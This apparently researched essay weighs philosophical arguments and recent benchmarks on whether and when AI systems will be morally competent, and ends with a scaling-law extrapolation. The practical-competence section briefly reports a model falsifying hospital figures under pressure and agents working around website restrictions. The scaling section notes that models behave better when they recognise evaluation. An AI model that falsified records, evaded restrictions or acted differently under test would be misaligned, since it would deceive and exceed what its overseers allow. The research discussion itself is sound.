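However, the theorem only rules out a single checker that works for every program. Engineers can often prove that a particular program stops, and they can write it so that the proof is easy. The drone could have a timer that aborts the strike unless the calculation finishes within two seconds. A typical language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, so capping the number of tokens ensures that it stops. Passamonti might reply that aborting by default is not a moral decision. That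 may be right, but it is a claim about what decisions are, and Turing's theorem does not support it.

If moral agency requires a guarantee that the agent will always decide, the argument rules out people as well as machines. People sometimes freeze, faint or dither, and nobody can examine a person and guarantee a decision in every possible situation, although Passamonti asserts that a human operator in the drone's place "would always decide on a new action". If it is enough that an agent normally decides in time, a machine could qualify, because a program may stop every time it runs even if nobody could have proved beforehand that it would. To exclude machines but not people, Passamonti would have to show that the limits on computation do not apply to human brains, but Passamonti does not attempt this.

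Almost no evidence could count against this argument as a forecast. Even if a drone had made a million good decisions in a row, its next decision would still not be guaranteed to be good. For the same reason, the argument gives no grounds to expect that such drones will fail often, or at all.

### The cost of finding the best action

A calculation that is certain to finish may still take too long. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how the work involved in a moral decision grows with the size of the problem, and begins with the example of a salad bar. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may both be delicious but horrible together, so a customer who wants the best possible salad has to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years to imagine at one per second. At a billion salads per second, fifty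 ingredients would take 13 days, and each additional ingredient would double the time.

Moral choices can combine in the same way. A nurse with twenty tasks could do them in about 2.4 billion billion orders, and the effect of each task depends on which ones came before it. Stenseke surveys known results about planning, predicting consequences, dealing with other agents who are also planning, reasoning from rules, and learning from examples. Most of these problems become unmanageable as they grow, at least in the worst case, and some cannot be solved by any general method. Even approximate answers often take too much computation. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and that developers should aim for the best machines that limited resources allow.

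Unlike Passamonti, Stenseke expects people to face such limits too, and suggests that a moral theory may need revising if following it would take impossible calculations. A nurse, for example, goes to the patient who can't breathe without first comparing billions of orders in which to treat everyone. Stenseke also accepts that the results may matter little for many real systems, such as self-driving cars. In a later thesis, Stenseke still recommends building moral machines, and doing so from the bottom up.

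A mathematical discovery, such as a fast general method for problems that most computer scientists believe have none, could overturn some of these results, but observing good behavior by machines could not. The results count decisively against a forecast that a machine will always find the best action. They are hardly any evidence against a forecast that it will do as well as a good nurse, which could be right even if the results stand.

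### Acting for moral reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 against autonomous weapons, on grounds that they thought no improvement in AI could remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post, sets out one of their arguments in premises:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, meaning reduce it to a complete list of principles.
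2. People cannot codify moral judgement.
3. So machines cannot exercise it.

Purves and colleagues support the second premise by citing several philosophers, including John McDowell, who held that however subtle a code of conduct is, there will be cases in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Purves and colleagues say their conclusion, if correct, would hold for AI "into perpetuity".

The post casts more doubt on the first premise. Programmers do not have to write out moral principles if a machine can infer its own from many cases, or if engineers can copy a human brain into a computer. Learning from cases is close to how language models later came to discuss moral problems. These models still consist of instructions, but the instructions are for arithmetic and do not state moral principles.

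Purves and colleagues could respond that such models only imitate moral judgement. An examiner can test this claim with new and altered cases. If a model kept judging them well, that would be strong evidence against the argument, while persistent failure would give it some support.

Their other argument is that even if a machine made good decisions, it could not make them for the right reasons. If a racist soldier killed only lawful targets but did it out of hatred, most of us would still think something was wrong. The blog post tests this argument with a hypothetical case in which a soldier with sound moral judgement but slow reactions chooses a wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine that cannot be guided by moral reasons does so 5% of the time. Many people would prefer the machine. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill*, a 2022 reply in the Journal of Applied Philosophy,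 adds that real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons either, and that a machine without reasons cannot act for the wrong ones.

These replies may justify using the weapon, but they don't support a prediction of moral competence, because anyone who gives them concedes that the machine doesn't act on moral considerations. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) offers a better reply for that purpose. On the standard theory of action, an agent acts for a reason when its mental states, such as a belief and a desire, cause the action in the right way. If a machine believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps because of this, it has acted for a moral reason.

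Semler also requires that the machine would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. For instance, a machine dividing money between two people should be able to change the shares if it learns that one stole from the other. This requirement is close to what "because" means in the definition of moral competence, and researchers can test whether a machine meets it.

One might object that machines have no beliefs or desires. Semler replies that, on the most popular theories, a belief does not have to feel like anything. Somebody who packs a passport for Zurich relies on the belief that Switzerland is a country, but probably has no experience of believing it. On those theories, a state is a belief because of how it represents the world, affects behaviour, or connects with other mental states, and a machine might have such states.

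### Consciousness and free will

Many philosophers think moral agency requires phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be that being. A machine without it could detect a burn and pull its arm away, but it would feel no pain. Semler examines several abilities that moral agency seems to require and argues that a machine could have all of them without feeling anything.

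A machine that had never felt pain, for example, could still know what causes it, that those in pain want it to stop, and that this is a reason not to cause it. People rely on similar knowledge when they think about other species. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, but we can understand why it would be wrong to cause it.

But the people who worry about octopuses have all felt some pain themselves, and the philosopher Carissa Véliz holds that an agent needs at least a sense of what pleasure and pain are to be morally competent. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that one could is partly speculative. But Semler asks why some slight experience of pain should turn a great deal of knowledge about suffering into real understanding. Semler accepts that this reply shifts the burden of proof more than it settles the question.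 It is also unlikely to persuade people who think that blame makes sense only for beings capable of emotions such as guilt.

Gudmunsen argues that consciousness can't be one of the conditions people apply when they judge who is a moral agent, because they judge this competently without knowing which other beings are conscious. Gudmunsen rests the argument on non-humans because a critic can say that people reasonably assume other humans are conscious. A critic can also say that a condition for moral agency may be real even if nobody can check whether a being meets it.

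Consciousness is an awkward condition to use in a forecast because nobody can check whether a machine has it. If someone claims that no machine will be a full moral agent because none will be conscious, nothing a machine does could refute the claim. But if full moral agency requires consciousness, a consistent forecaster cannot give it a higher probability than consciousness. The surveyed AI researchers' median estimate for subjective experience by 2034 was 25%. Someone who accepts both that estimate and the requirement should put the probability of a full moral agent by then at 25% or less.

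The objection from free will is that hardware and software determine everything a machine does, so it could never have done otherwise. But Hew, who is skeptical of artificial moral agency, notes that the brain may be deterministic too, and it still gives rise to intentions. Adding chance to the machine would not answer the objection, because language models already pick many of their words partly at random and this doesn't make them any freer.

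DeBaets replies that moral agency cannot require complete freedom because nobody has it. People choose within limits set by their circumstances, their abilities and what they have already done, and a machine could choose within the limits of its design. Many philosophers go further and say that the freedom responsibility requires is the ability to respond to reasons. On their view, the experiments that provide evidence about acting for reasons also provide evidence about free will. Those who think responsibility requires freedom from all prior causes have to explain how people come to have it, and they could not tell from a machine's behaviour whether the machine has it.

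### What each argument would rule out

The table assumes, for the sake of comparison, that each argument is sound.

| Argument | Rules out analytical competence? | Rules out practical competence? | Rules out full moral agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans supplied all the rules (Hew) | No | No | Yes, with the methods foreseeable in 2014 |
| Nobody can guarantee a decision (Passamonti) | Only if competence requires a guarantee | Only if competence requires a guarantee | Yes, for machines that learn from examples |
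| The best action takes too long to compute (Stenseke) | Only perfect competence | Only perfect competence | No |
| People cannot codify moral judgement (Purves and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machines cannot act for moral reasons (Purves and colleagues) | Only if they cannot judge for moral reasons either | Yes | Yes |
| Machines are not conscious | Only if moral understanding requires feeling | Only if moral motivation requires feeling | Yes |
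| Machines have no free will | No | No | Yes |

Hew's argument does not apply to competence, because where an ability came from does not determine whether an agent has it. A child whose parents taught her not to lie may now refrain because lying would hurt someone, and a trained model could in principle do the same. Someone who fully accepts Hew's argument could therefore still believe there is a 95% chance that AI systems will have analytical competence by 2030.

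Only the two arguments of Purves and colleagues directly challenge the possibility of moral competence. They are also more open to evidence than most of the others, though this depends on what it means to act for a reason. Researchers can test for it if Semler's account is right. But if an agent must also feel moved by a reason, as Véliz holds, the argument becomes another version of the consciousness requirement, for which there is no agreed test.

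## Whether current language models are already morally competent

Since 2025, researchers have run many tests of moral reasoning on language models, and some think the models already have part of moral competence. Forecasters need to know whether this is true, because it would be a mistake to give "AI will analyse moral cases well by 2035" a 60% chance if AI systems already do so.

The results conflict, partly because the tests measure different things. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. A moral test might partly measure the length of an answer, how well it imitates a philosopher's style, or whether the case was in the model's training data.

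### Blind comparisons with people

Kilov and colleagues (2025) split moral reasoning into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, judging how much each one matters, giving reasons why, combining the reasons into a verdict, and noticing what further information would help. Six models and 22 members of the public did these tasks for twelve vignettes from earlier research. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which came from a machine, and picked the better one on each task.

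The researchers summarised the comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score β such that system i beats system j with probability 1/(1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)). They fixed the score for the human answers at 0. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.33 for picking out relevant features, so a judge would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. GPT-4o did significantly better than the human answers on four of the five tasks, and none of the six models did significantly worse than the human answers on any task.

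Published vignettes are too easy a test because they may have been in the models' training data and their writers have already left out most of the irrelevant details. Someone who finds an injured person in the street has to notice the injury and ignore details such as the lighting and the day of the week. For a second experiment, the researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite twelve unpublished stories with fewer morally loaded words and with the relevant facts mixed in among irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional philosophers.

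This time Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 for picking out relevant features, meaning judges would prefer the human answer about 59% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than the public, while the other three models did about as well. But no system differed significantly from the public at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better than the public at noticing missing information.

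The decline is weaker evidence than it first appears. The two experiments used different cases and different judges, mostly North American in one and mostly British in the other. The scores also only compare the models' answers with the human ones, so better human answers would have produced the same drop. The human answers were hard to beat because the researchers picked the best one for each case but used each model's first answer. The philosophers did no better than the public on any task, perhaps because they are no better at analysing everyday dilemmas or because judges who compare two texts online cannot recognise better analysis.

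Models tend to do well in moral Turing tests, which are blind comparisons of human and model answers to moral questions. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* cites work by Dillion and colleagues in which a model rivalled an expert ethicist in *perceived* moral expertise. Such tests can measure only perceptions, and Lazar notes that length and style often sway the judges. The human answers are also becoming less reliable, because some of them may come from chatbots. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 30% and 90% of online survey responses may be compromised, and one study in which language models were involved in up to 45% of submissions.

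### Grading against a rubric

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) graded answers against rubrics instead of asking judges which answer they preferred. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. In about 59% of the scenarios, the model advises a person, such as someone wondering whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In the rest, the model itself has to act.

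Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically detrimental. Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides which criteria an answer meets. A perfect answer, which meets every positive criterion and avoids everything the negative ones describe, scores 100, and an answer that does the reverse scores 0. For criteria j with weights pⱼ, the score is therefore

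100 × Σ cⱼ|pⱼ| / Σ |pⱼ|,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer satisfies criterion j and 0 if it does not. An answer satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes.

In one scenario, an AI chess tutor must decide whether to give its best students fewer hints two weeks before a championship. The students rely on it so heavily that their coaches worry about their ability to think for themselves. Of the four criteria in the table, the one about tournament results comes from the actual rubric, and the other three are invented.

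| Criterion | Weight | What the answer does | Weight earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that evening students hardly get to use the tutor | +3 | Notes it | 3 |
| Links stunted thinking to worse tournament results | +2 | Omits it | 0 |
| Suggests explaining the change to parents | +1 | Suggests it | 1 |
| Recommends hiding the change from the coaches | −2 | Avoids it | 2 |

The answer scores 6 out of 8, or 75. A blank page would score 25 here because it recommends nothing harmful. Negative criteria carry only about a tenth of the total weight across the benchmark, so a blank page would score about 10 overall.

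On average, the 14 reasoning models in the study satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm, 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations, and 48% of those about logical process, which cover how the considerations bear on one another. Neither a model's size nor its skill at mathematics and coding predicted its scores. Chiu and colleagues concluded that the progress of reasoning models in technical subjects had not fully carried over to moral ones.

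However, these figures describe the models' thinking traces, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer, and several companies release only a summary of that text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last on logical process, with 27%. In the chess case, its summary described the model as analysing the effects on students, parents and coaches, but included little about what those effects were. When *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* later graded final answers instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score of 13 models. Its poor result on the traces probably reflects Google's summaries more than the model's moral reasoning.

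### What a score of 70 means

Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar, who wrote that reanalysis in June 2026, objected more broadly that the philosophers had listed everything a good analysis might mention, while the models had written ordinary answers. Few writers would include every possible consideration in such an answer. So Zhu and Lazar had the models write rubrics too, and the same automated judge checked how much of the human rubric each model's rubric covered in 100 cases.

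| Model | Human content in the model's rubric | Score of the model's open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

The leading models and the four small ones, which have between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all covered most of what the experts thought important. Two of the small models covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On open answers, every strong model scored at least 9.8 points higher than the weak ones, but rubrics barely separate the two groups.

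Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models know which considerations matter and mainly lack the ability to organise them into an analysis. They may be right, but a list of 20 or more fairly general points about honesty, the people affected and the long-term consequences might match much of almost any rubric, especially when the judge only looks for the same underlying idea. Grading each model's rubric against the human rubric for a different case would test this. If it still covered 70% of the content, the original 89% would be weak evidence for their inference.

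The models' rubrics also contained many points that the experts had missed. Across 100 cases and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the human one. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned sound reasoning in general, such as separating facts from assumptions, and Zhu and Lazar accept that someone could deny these are moral considerations. The two sides were about even on consequences, harms and benefits, but the experts more often mentioned general duties and consequences specific to the case.

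Zhu and Lazar also argued that many of the experts' criteria were badly written. The instructions for *MoReBench* required each criterion to reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were also among the 13 models tested, applied this rule to the human rubrics and reworded 44% of the criteria. This raised the models' average score from 70.9 to 89.3. Part of the increase corrects a real fault, because some of the original criteria combined several demands. But Gemma 3 4B, a small model, now scored 89.0, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly every model scored about 89 on the reworded test, so it is too easy to show which of them reasons well.

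Whether 70 was a bad score depends on how people would do. Zhu and Lazar write that without a human comparison on the original task, nobody can tell whether 60% is above or below human level. *MoReBench* itself includes a small human comparison, although it was meant to check the rubrics. Six experts each wrote deliberately poor, middling and good 500-word answers to a set of 30 cases, and the rubric scores separated the three levels. The good answers averaged 0.53. Five other experts, who argued for the opposite conclusions, averaged 0.55.

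The experts' score of 0.53 is ambiguous because the paper describes a scale from 0 to 100 but prints a formula that runs from −1 to 1. If 0.53 means 53 out of 100, the leading models comfortably outscored the experts. If the experts' score uses the printed formula and the models' scores don't, 0.53 corresponds to about 77 out of 100, and the experts did slightly better. The experts also had to keep to about 500 words, and longer answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to meet a criterion. On either reading, experts trying to write a good answer fell far short of 100, so a model's score of 70 is poor evidence that it reasons badly.

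### Ignoring what does not matter

In 2026, Kilov and colleagues returned to the problem of irrelevant detail with a much larger test, MORPH-1K. It has 1,000 computer-generated cases, each with noisy versions that add irrelevant details, an unrelated short story or an old chat about something else. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of every version. The researchers converted the lists into vectors, strings of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how similar the vectors' directions were, with a similarity of 1 meaning exactly the same direction. They used this method to avoid relying on human judges or another model's moral sense.

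Lazar says the models "see right through the noise". The average similarity between a model's clean and noisy lists was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists about unrelated cases. Noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about.

That reading is generous because 0.61 is a low threshold. Two lists about the same hospital will mention the same patients and doctors even if one leaves out the moral point. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model giving generic, template-like answers would also pass, and that their measure may be too coarse to detect some moral changes. The measure can at least detect gross failure, since a model with only half a billion parameters scored no higher than 0.61 under several kinds of noise.

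MORPH-1K also does not settle whether current models are morally competent. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* cites Shaw and colleagues (2026), who found that emotional distractions could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30% even in fairly clear cases. This finding and the MORPH-1K result could both be correct, because a model that has just read a sad story might notice the same features of a case as before but weigh them differently.

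### Rankings that depend on the order of the question

Wasson and colleagues tested how models weigh one wrong against another. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, for all 21 pairs of seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. They repeated this at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which produced 60 sets of choices. In 36 of them, the options the model favoured fitted a single ranking from worst to least bad. The choices clearly have some structure, because a model that picked its favourites at random would manage this in only about one set in 400.

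The structure is weak, though. Only 8 sets passed when the researchers required the model to follow a ranking with at least 90% probability in every pair. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking, or changed whether and how the choices formed cycles. In one of these, the ranking from xAI's Grok almost reversed.

An evaluation that reported only averages would have found stable moral priorities where there were none. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's choices, four of the five models seemed to share a sensible ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much like the ranking most people give. But these rankings matched none of the individual sets of choices they came from.

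The five models in this study had to answer with reasoning switched off, and the study left out Claude because Anthropic does not release the necessary probabilities. People's moral judgements also shift with the order of the options. The result is therefore evidence only against the judgements these five models make without reasoning, and they might do better if they could reason first.

The coherence test by Lazar's group, in which the best models scored 70% to 80%, points to a related fault in models' values. The researchers built 100 ladders, each with seven versions of a statement in which one good feature grew. A ladder might run from saving one person to saving a thousand. When asked to compare the versions directly, the models put them in the expected order about 97% of the time. The researchers then had the models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. A model with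 coherent values should choose saving a thousand people over a new public library at least as often as it chooses saving ten. Even the best models often broke this pattern. The researchers ran each comparison only 20 times, so chance may explain some of the failures, but the models' choices evidently don't always match the order they give when asked directly.

Models can also be overconfident. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a study led by Hadi Hosseini at Penn State in which chatbots chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in traits such as age, number of dependants and drinking habits. In earlier studies, hundreds of people given the same choices weighed several traits, whereas the chatbots tended to fixate on one, such as drinking. People also often expressed indecision, but the chatbots almost never did, even when flipping a coin was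 one of the options.

A model that differs from the public is not necessarily wrong, particularly as the public in those studies had no specified medical training. Hosseini suggests that people may express indecision because they don't want to accept agency, which is not obviously a virtue. Libert and colleagues even penalise indecision, marking a model down on decisiveness when its choices split close to half and half. A model could express indecision and still meet this condition if it always chose to flip a coin between equally deserving patients. It would admit that neither had the better claim, and it would treat every such pair in the same way.

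### What sceptics and optimists disagree about

Sceptics suspect that models only imitate moral reasoning. Using new cases makes this less likely than it was when every test used famous dilemmas, because a model cannot have memorised the answer to a newly written story. But it could still have learned a style of analysis that suits almost any story. Ordinary vignettes would rarely reveal this, and the cases in MORPH-1K may be especially easy to handle by formula because a language model wrote them.

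Sceptics also object that the models' answers are fragile. One defence, which Lazar raises as a possibility, is that if a model's answers vary but repeated sampling converges on a clear result, that result is the model's true answer. This is reasonable when answers to identical questions vary randomly. It works less well when the answers depend on which option came first, because averaging then produces a ranking that the model may not follow in any actual conversation.

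Another defence is that a model used by millions of people *should* be able to reason from several moral standpoints. Haas and colleagues hold something like this, and Wasson and colleagues tested whether it could explain their results. They checked whether each set of choices could have come from a mixture of internally consistent rankings, as if a different reasonable person had made each choice. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted, so this kind of pluralism doesn't explain most of the instability.

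Lazar, probably the best-known optimist, largely agrees with the sceptics about standpoint. He says that current models can easily produce a justification for any side of a problem, and that coherence across cases is the frontier of AI moral reasoning. His optimism is mostly about single cases, while the strongest sceptical results are mostly about whether judgements are coherent across cases, so the two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

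### Analytical competence in written cases

On short written cases, current leading models very probably match an ordinary adult at identifying the considerations that matter, and may match an expert. The blind comparisons, the rubrics and MORPH-1K all support this. Each has serious flaws, but the flaws are different, so all three are unlikely to be misleading in the same direction.

It is less certain that current models can weigh those considerations within a single case. Models scored worst on logical process in *MoReBench*, and distractions seem to affect their verdicts more than they affect their lists of features. But people are also far from perfect at this, and the experts' scores suggest that the models are at least in the same range. A forecaster could reasonably think it more likely than not that models already have this part of moral competence at the level of a typical adult.

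Neither judgement covers reasoning across many cases. A person whose ranking of wrongs depended on which one you mentioned first would not seem to have thought much about them. Models that reason before answering may already do better than the ones Wasson and colleagues tested, but until someone shows this, forecasts have to treat coherent moral judgement as a future development.

A better test would give people and models the same new cases and the same word limit, and have experts grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. It would also change the facts that do matter, which MORPH-1K doesn't do. In the chess case, an examiner could add that the championship bars any player who has trained with an AI tutor. A model that still recommended gradually reducing hints would be reciting general advice.

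### Practical competence in open settings

Libert and colleagues come closest to testing conduct. They placed models in three simulated jobs, which were monitoring a factory with a chemical leak, giving technical support to a confused elderly customer, and answering questions about a financial company's privacy policy. Each job followed a scripted history that ended in one choice between two defensible actions. They ran each job 3,500 times per model, varying the wording, stakes and instructions.

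Many choices did change with the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a support agent, could recommend an upgrade to a customer who had earlier turned one down because of the cost. It did so in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial, but in only 2% when it was half the customer's monthly pension. One would expect this kind of change from an agent that responds to the customer's interests.

The models' choices also changed with the wording, which should have made no difference. With the stakes held constant, paraphrasing the scenario changed how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points, and by more than 50 points in at least one job for eight of the nine models. Doing well in one job did not predict doing well in another. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the four conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the privacy questions.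 The models' averages across all three jobs ranged from 0.53 to 0.75.

Even high scores are not always reassuring. Several models did almost perfectly on the leak by doing what the engineer asked, however serious the leak was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured openness about privacy, even when the reason for it no longer applied. It still favoured giving the customer details after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

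The simulation did not test people in these jobs, so it is unclear how much a change of wording would sway a tired human operator. The jobs were also far from open-ended. Libert and colleagues claim only that a model whose verdicts are unstable in a controlled setting will also give unstable verdicts in a less controlled one. That seems likely, although a real employer could add checks that the simulation lacked.

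Real settings also involve more than text. Lazar remarks that anyone who describes a real choice in fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the work of noticing what matters. The EgoNormia benchmark instead uses frames from first-person video, and its designers found that models were far worse than people at understanding physical and social norms. Lazar's group thought many of EgoNormia's multiple-choice questions were ambiguous, so it annotated 190 clips using its own method. The group has no human baseline for these clips yet and makes no definitive claim about how well models do.

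Most of the evidence suggests that current models lack practical competence in open settings. The small model in Dana's role falsified a hospital's figures under pressure, and much stronger agents have worked around restrictions on real websites. Kilov and colleagues suggest that analytical competence could help, because developers can use a model's moral reasoning to train its conduct. If so, models might gain practical competence sooner than the years spent on machine ethics would suggest, but a forecaster should still start by assuming that they don't have it yet. Newer models have replaced most of those that Libert and colleagues tested, so it would be worth repeating the three jobs before relying even on that assumption.

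## Turning a measured trend into a date

In 2019, Lazar had no long series of measurements to extend when forecasting the moral competence of language models, but at least one now exists. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave the same kind of dilemma to 75 configurations of language models, from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, and found that larger models tended to make choices closer to those people make. Takemoto summarised this in a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's size, data or computation to its measured performance. A forecaster can use the formula to estimate a year by guessing how fast models will grow. Almost every step of this short calculation depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

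### Nine preferences and one distance

The dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing somebody. Takemoto generated 10,000 scenarios by varying nine factors: the characters' age, gender, social status, physical fitness, species (people or pets) and number, whether they were crossing the road legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. Models that reason at length before answering were given only the first 5,000 because they are slow.

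For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much it changed a model's choices on average when the other factors stayed the same. The human figure for species is about 0.6, meaning people are about 60 percentage points more likely to spare humans than pets. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), an earlier study of 52 models, gives human figures of about 0.6 for saving the larger group, 0.5 for the young over the old, 0.3 for high over low social status, 0.2 for the fit over the overweight, and 0.1 for women over men.

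A model therefore has nine numbers, m₁ to m₉, and the average of the human participants has another nine, h₁ to h₉. The distance between them is

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²].

D is zero if the model gives every factor the same weight as people do on average, and it rises if the model gives a factor less or more weight than they do. GPT-4, for instance, scored above 0.9 for both species and number, so it almost always saved people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

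A program that flipped a coin would score zero on all nine factors, and by the rounded human figures its distance would be about 1.1. Takemoto's simplest equation that allows for differences between families of models is

log₁₀ D = 0.142 − 0.096 log₁₀ S,

where S is the model's size in billions of parameters. This gives a distance of about 1.4 for a model with one billion parameters, 1.1 for ten billion and 0.7 for 1,000 billion. A typical model with ten billion parameters is therefore no closer to people than the coin is. It doesn't choose at random, but its preferences are as far from human ones as having no preferences would be.

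### From size to years

Rounded off, the relationship is D ∝ S^−0.10. This is a power law, so multiplying the size by a given number always multiplies the distance by the same factor. Making a model ten times as large multiplies the distance by 10^−0.10, or about 0.79, which reduces it by about 21%. Halving the distance takes a model 2^10, or 1,024, times as large, because 1,024^−0.10 = ½.

The estimated exponent has a standard error of 0.01, which measures how much the estimate might vary by chance between samples of models. Halving the distance would take a model about 2,200 times as large if the true exponent is 0.09, and about 550 times as large if it is 0.11.

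If the leading models grow by a factor of g each year and the exponent is α, the distance halves every ln 2 / (α ln g) years. The table uses two illustrative growth rates.

| Exponent | Growth in size that halves D | Years if size triples every year | Years if size grows 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 2,200 times | 7.0 | 19.0 |
| 0.10 | 1,024 times | 6.3 | 17.1 |
| 0.11 | 550 times | 5.7 | 15.5 |

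Counting from the start of 2027, the middle row gives 2033 or 2044, depending on the guess about how fast models will grow. That guess changes the date by 11 years, while the standard error changes it by two at most. If models stop growing, the formula gives no date.

Tripling every year would be hard to sustain. Developers usually train larger models on more text, and the computation needed is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of text. If both grew 1,024-fold, training would take about a million times as much computation as it does now.

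The shape of the curve is also uncertain. The power law had an R² (the share of the variation between models that a fit accounts for) of 0.50. A logarithmic curve, on which every tenfold increase in size subtracts the same amount from D, had an R² of 0.47. Even the power law's small advantage is doubtful, because one R² was calculated for log D and the other for D itself.

The two curves look similar over the sizes that Takemoto measured and then separate quickly. A logarithmic curve that agreed with the equation above at one billion and at 1,000 billion parameters would halve the distance again after a further 40-fold increase in size, approximately. At the faster growth rate, that would take three years instead of six. After a further increase of about 1,500-fold, the curve would reach zero and then turn negative. A distance can't be negative, so the logarithmic curve must fail at some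 point, but we can't tell from the data when.

### What half the distance would mean

We have no reason to think that moral competence begins at any particular value of D, such as half the present distance. Forecasts of general capability face a similar problem. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tracks pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged as the loss fell below 0.8, but Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that they would appear at those levels. Someone with a perfect forecast of the loss could have predicted when it would fall below 0.8 without knowing that these abilities would emerge then.

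A forecaster could choose a more meaningful threshold, such as the typical distance between one country's preferences and the world average. A model within that threshold would differ from the world average no more than a typical country does. But this would still be a threshold for moral performance, and a questionable one, because average preferences can be wrong.

Suppose a model matched people on six factors but gave no weight to social status, fitness or gender when ranking lives. Its distance from the public's preferences would be √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.37. It would narrowly miss the 2033 milestone of about 0.36, which is half the distance of a typical model with 1,000 billion parameters. The model could reach the milestone by adopting a little of the public's prejudice about status, fitness and gender. Takemoto acknowledges that the measure reflects the average preferences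 of mostly Western participants, not a universal moral standard.

The Moral Machine does not test conduct either. Anthropic's reports on its recent models include a short trend in something closer to practical competence, a score for misaligned behaviour in automated tests. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, the score falls as the pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But models have also become more aware of when they are being evaluated, according to the same report, so part of the improvement may appear only under test. Nobody outside the company can fit a curve to the scores, because there are only four models and their sizes are unpublished.

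### Scatter around the curve

An R² of 0.50 leaves half the variation unexplained. A typical model lies about 24% above or 20% below the curve given by Takemoto's equation. A tenfold difference in size would change D by about as much, so a well-made model can match an average one ten times as large. A milestone could easily come two years early or late at the faster growth rate, and nearly six at the slower one. The scatter seemed to shrink among the largest models, so these margins may be too wide for the leading ones.

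Some of the scatter probably comes from post-training. bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that one version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians, with a figure of 0.7, and that the next version favoured pedestrians just as strongly. People are nearly indifferent between passengers and pedestrians. Anthropic's update from Claude 3 to Claude 3.5 moved its mid-size model, Sonnet, closer to human preferences and its small model, Haiku, further from them. So a developer's next update could change a model's preferences more than years of growth would.

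The model sizes are partly guesswork. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish theirs, so for GPT and Claude models Takemoto used estimates from a paper about detecting errors in clinical notes. If the models at the top of the range had 300 billion parameters instead of 1,000 billion, the same fall in distance would have taken less growth, so the exponent would be about 0.12 and halving the distance would take roughly 300 times the size. Official figures can also be ambiguous. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for each token.

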